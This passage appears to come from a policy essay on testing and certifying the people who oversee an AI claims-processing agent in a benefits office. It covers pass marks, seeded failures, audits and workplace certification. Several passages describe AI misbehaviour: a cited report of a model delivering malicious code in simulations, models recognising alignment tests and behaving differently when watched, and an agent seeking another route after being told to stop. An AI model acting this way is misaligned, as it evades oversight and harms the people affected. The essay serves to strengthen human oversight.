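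The exam software should record which documents candidates open, and the examiners should ask candidates how sure they are of their conclusions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. Participants were confident even as they missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. A candidate who does this needs to learn where to look, and telling her to be more careful would achieve little.

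### Setting the pass mark

Suppose the live office handles 10,000 claims a year and the agent gets 100 of them wrong. The town council puts the cost of a failure that gets through at 600 euros, including the harm to the household, and the cost of a false alarm at 15 euros in staff time and delay. If an overseer handles a share *G* of the failures well and has a false-alarm rate of *F*, the loss per year in euros is

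100 × (1 − G) × 600 + 9,900 × F × 15.

With nobody overseeing the agent, the loss is 60,000 euros. If the council wants a certified overseer to keep it below a third of that, the pass mark is

G ≥ 67% + 2.5 × F.

A candidate who raised no false alarms would have to handle 67% of failures well, and one with a false-alarm rate of 5% would need to handle about 79% well. Anna's false-alarm rate is 10%, so she would need 91%. She notices too few failures to reach that, even if she dealt perfectly with every one she noticed. Clara, who handles 85% of failures well and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, passes easily.

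The pass mark depends on the monetary value placed on the harm of a winter without heating, so elected councillors should choose that figure and publish it. If they doubled the cost of a missed failure to 1,200 euros and still wanted to prevent two thirds of the loss, each false alarm would count half as much against a candidate. A needless halt of the whole agent should count separately, because it could delay hundreds of payments and costs far more than opening one file unnecessarily.

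Even three days of testing give only a rough estimate of a candidate's hit rate. A candidate who notices 32 of 40 failures could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 65% to 90%, so candidates close to the pass mark should sit a second exam. The pass mark also depends on candidates doing as well at work as in the exam, where failures are more than three times as common.

### When the exam leaves out a step

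Passing the full exam would support the claim that the holder can find and deal with eight kinds of failure by this agent during normal work. A shorter exam would support a narrower claim.

| What the examiners leave out | What a pass would still show |
|---|---|
| Noticing: they announce each failure | The holder can deal with a failure that someone else has found |
| Diagnosing: an expert explains the cause | The holder can spot a failure and respond to it with an expert's help |
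| Deciding: a manual gives the response | The holder can find a fault and follow instructions |
| Intervening: candidates write down what they would do | The holder can advise on what to do |
| Odd-looking but correct claims | The holder catches failures, but may also interfere with unusual claims that are right |

The difference can decide who passes. If the examiners announced every failure, and Anna did as well with the eight she had missed as with the others, she would handle 69% of them well. With no normal claims in the exam, she could raise no false alarms, so the pass mark would be 67%. She would be certified despite having failed the full exam by a wide margin. An employer who read only the word "certified" could not tell which exam she had passed.

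### Failures that no overseer can see

Some failures leave nothing for an overseer to find. If an applicant never mentions a second job, the file will probably contain no sign of it, as Chohlas-Wood points out. An exam shouldn't mark candidates down for missing such a failure. Before using a scenario, the examiners could give it to experts who see the same screens as the candidates but have unlimited time. If the experts can't find the fault, it should go on a list of failures the certificate doesn't cover.

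That list may grow. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in December that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Monitors often rely on the text in which an agent reasons about what to do next. If that text became less informative, Anna could lose one of her main clues without becoming any less skilled. The office would then need better tools, such as an automatic comparison between each payment and the documents behind it.

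### When to test again

Anna's certificate applies to the agent she was tested on, but the agent's maker may release a new version every month. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat a test after such updates or after staff changes. Repeating the whole exam after every monthly update would take 36 days a year.

The office can test the agent first. It could run 3,000 old claims with known answers through the new version. If no new kind of error appears, the office can be 95% confident that such errors affect fewer than one claim in 1,000, because

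0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A rate of one in 1,000 would still mean ten claims a year in this office, so the check reduces the need for retesting but doesn't remove it. If a new kind of error appears, Anna could take a half-day exam on that error alone. She should also take one if a familiar warning sign disappears, for instance because the new version no longer marks claims where its confidence is low.

A larger change calls for the full exam, such as when the agent gains permission to order payments that a clerk used to approve, or when the benefit rules change so much that old claims are no longer a fair test. Anna should also be retested if the share of seeded failures she catches falls, even if the software hasn't changed.

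If examiners put the real agent in a simulated office and wait for it to fail, the agent may detect the test and behave differently. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report from AISI, found that an Anthropic model tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of simulated tasks and a later version in 0.3%. They could not confidently attribute the drop to better alignment, because the newer models also recognised much more often that they were being tested for alignment.

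If an agent behaved well in the exam but badly at work, candidates would have no failures to catch. Examiners can avoid this by replaying recorded failures or editing the agent's output. But a recording can't respond to the candidate. If Anna tells the agent to stop sending letters, a live agent might look for another way to send them, while a recorded one can do only what the examiners prepared. Examiners would have to write several continuations for each scenario, or have a person play the agent.

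### Finding out what overseers missed

To check whether exam scores predict live performance, researchers need to know how many live failures each overseer missed. This is the hardest part of the project because a missed failure leaves no record. The office's files don't distinguish the wrong decisions Anna let through from the right ones.

*Seeded test items* get round this, because the office knows the right answer in advance. Airports use them, and American clinical laboratories have to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples, as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper, from the AI safety testing organisation Apollo Research, proposes seeding flaws into the work of AI agents inside the leading AI companies. According to the paper, nobody has yet run or published such a test of the companies'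 human reviewers.

Pistillo and colleagues also warn that seeded tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch, since people behave differently when they suspect a test. Seeded failures also cover only the kinds of failure somebody thought of. Because a seeded failure could get past the reviewer and harm the public, an office should never put one into a real person's claim. It can instead invent applicants and block every letter and payment to them, though real applicants will still wait slightly longer while Anna deals with the invented ones.

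*Audits of random samples* can find failures that nobody anticipated. SNAP's auditors re-examine the file, interview the household again and collect new information, so they may find even the second job that the file doesn't mention. The trouble is that they find so few failures per overseer. Suppose Anna flags 1,000 of the year's 10,000 claims, and 80 of them are real failures. Auditors check 900 of the 9,000 claims she didn't flag and find two more. That suggests she missed about 20 in all, so her estimated hit rate is

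80 / (80 + 20) = 80%.

But with only two failures found, the number she missed could be anywhere from about 2 to 72, and her hit rate from 53% to 97%. Audits are much better for judging a large group of overseers than for judging one person like Anna.

They can also hurt the people whose claims are in the sample. A second interview is intrusive, and a household may learn that it has to repay money it has already spent on heating. The office could promise not to reclaim overpayments caused by its own mistakes. A household that was wrongly refused may not learn of the mistake until after the winter. Auditors shouldn't know what Anna decided, because they might simply agree with her.

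*Incident reviews* start from complaints, appeals and visible breakdowns. They can uncover failures that no examiner would have invented, and give investigators time to work out why nobody stopped them. But they miss people who were harmed but didn't complain, and organisations can be slow to recognise an incident. In New Zealand, the prime minister and the responsible minister told Parliament that no benefits had been cut, days before the ministry confirmed that some payments had been wrongly suspended. An overseer who expects to be blamed may also keep quiet about a near miss.

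*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies randomly sample their agents' work and record whether a person reviewed each item and whether any defect was found during the review, after it or in live use. A benefits office could improve its log by recording the same information. The log would then show how many faults got past the overseer and were found later, but not how many remain undiscovered.

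Of these measures, only seeded items give enough data on each person. An office could use audits to correct the seeded results. If its overseers caught 85% of seeded failures but only an estimated 70% of real ones, based on audits, the seeded results would overstate how well they catch real failures. Incident reviews could then supply new kinds of failure to seed.

### A study of whether the exam works

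A convincing study might recruit 600 overseers at 200 offices that use the same agent. Overseers in half the offices, chosen at random, would take the exam at the start. The others would spend the same three days on ordinary claims and take the exam a year later. Researchers would assign whole offices, as the Perth team did with schools, to keep details of the staged failures from reaching overseers who hadn't yet taken the exam. They would keep all scores secret and let everyone do the job, whatever their score.

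The main outcome would be the share of seeded failures that each overseer handled well over the year. Seeding five a month would give each overseer 60. If overseers handle 80% well on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between them, 60 failures would give a reliability of 0.80. The researchers would also count false alarms and appeals, and fix the staff time available per claim. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, recommends a fixed time budget for studies of human review. Without one, an overseer could catch more failures by taking twice as long, which might require more staff time than the office has.

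If exam scores had a correlation of 0.4 with later performance among the first 300 people tested, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.30 to 0.49, or slightly wider if colleagues in the same office had similar results. This would be precise enough to tell a useful exam from a worthless one, and to compare the exam with a cheap written test.

Comparing the offices that gave the exam with those that waited would show whether the exam made oversight worse. With about 18,000 seeded failures in each group, the study could detect a fall of about three percentage points in the share handled well, after allowing for similar results from the same person and the same office. If the exam made people overconfident, they would handle a smaller share of failures well than the untested group, even if the exam still ranked them correctly.

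The researchers would also need to check that the exam predicts performance on real failures. If exam scores and that performance have a correlation of 0.4, the better-scoring half of the overseers should handle about 83% of real failures well, and the other half about 77%. If 1% of claims are wrong, the two halves would miss about 17 and 23 failures per 10,000 claims. Reviewers would have to concentrate on risky claims to detect such a small difference at a reasonable cost. Chohlas-Wood notes that many American states already use statistical models to choose cases for review. If a model could pick out a tenth of the claims that contained half of the missed failures, the reviewers would need to check about 17,000 claims from each half of the overseers.

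At an hour per claim, full audits would take one person more than 20 years. Reviewers could instead check each file briefly before the payment goes out, which took about 7.5 minutes per case in one state's timing exercises. Even if they found only half the errors this way and had to check twice as many claims, the work would take one person between five and six years. A national benefits agency could spare that much staff time. Reviewers would also correct some mistakes before they reached the applicants, which makes it easier to justify leaving low scorers in their jobs.

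The researchers should define success in advance. The exam should predict live performance better than a CV or a written test does, people who pass should keep losses within the council's limit at work, and the tested offices should do no worse than the others.

### Certifying the workplace instead

Much of what an overseer achieves depends on the employer, and a three-day exam would show little of this. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) trace automation bias partly to how the maker designs the software and partly to conditions the employer controls. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) hold that effective overseers need knowledge, the power to act, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) explain that fatigue or threats can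 take away that control and that poor working conditions can reduce motivation.

An office can also discourage people from using their skills. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes how people from outside government examined Avola, a tool that recommends decisions on benefits. One of them pointed out that caseworkers may not have time to disagree with the tool, and may have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff whenever they do. In such an office, even Clara might approve a doubtful claim at the end of a long day.

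A test of the whole workplace would cover the automatic monitors as well as the people. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both. They report that monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and that people read about 50 of them after AI systems have filtered and summarised the rest. Because so few reach a person, the filter probably affects how many flaws are caught far more than the readers' skill does.

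They would also time the response. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the run. The reviewer may have needed that long to understand the problem, or may have been waiting for permission. An individual exam could detect only a delay in understanding the problem.

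Individual scores don't add up to a team's score either. If two overseers each miss 20% of failures independently, both will miss only 4%. But some failures are hard for everyone. If the correlation between their misses is 0.3, both will miss

0.2² + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8.8%,

more than twice as many. The office can find out which figure is closer to the truth only by testing the two together. People who share a job may also leave it to each other. When Gaube and colleagues tried out a template for describing who oversees what in a hiring process, it revealed this risk between two appointed overseers. Filling in such a template costs little, and it is a good use for a checklist.

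One reason to certify individuals rather than offices is that staff change. An office that passed its test in March with Clara on duty may depend on Anna by June and still hold the same certificate. An office can also score well on average despite having one very weak overseer. Clara could take a personal certificate to her next employer, but not a workplace one. Article 26 of the AI Act also requires the people assigned to oversight to be competent, so an office can't comply through good software and a sensible rota alone.

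Inspectors also couldn't run months of seeded tests in every town hall. Under pressure to cover thousands of offices, they could soon be issuing workplace certificates after just a visit and a checklist.

Even so, a town that can pay for only one kind of test should probably test the workplace rather than the individual. In the experiments on automation bias, working conditions made at least as much difference as the person did. A seeded test uses the office's own agent, staff and workload, so it depends much less on simulator performance carrying over to real work. It also shows which overseers are struggling, at little extra cost. An individual exam would be most useful for someone about to supervise an agent alone, before any seeded results exist.

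Towns could start testing overseers before the legal duties for high-risk systems apply in December 2027. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until then, only contracts are likely to settle whether a person can really take over when the AI fails. A town buying an AI agent to handle claims could write a test with planted failures into the contract and withhold part of the price until its own staff catch an agreed share of them using the supplier's screens and stop button.
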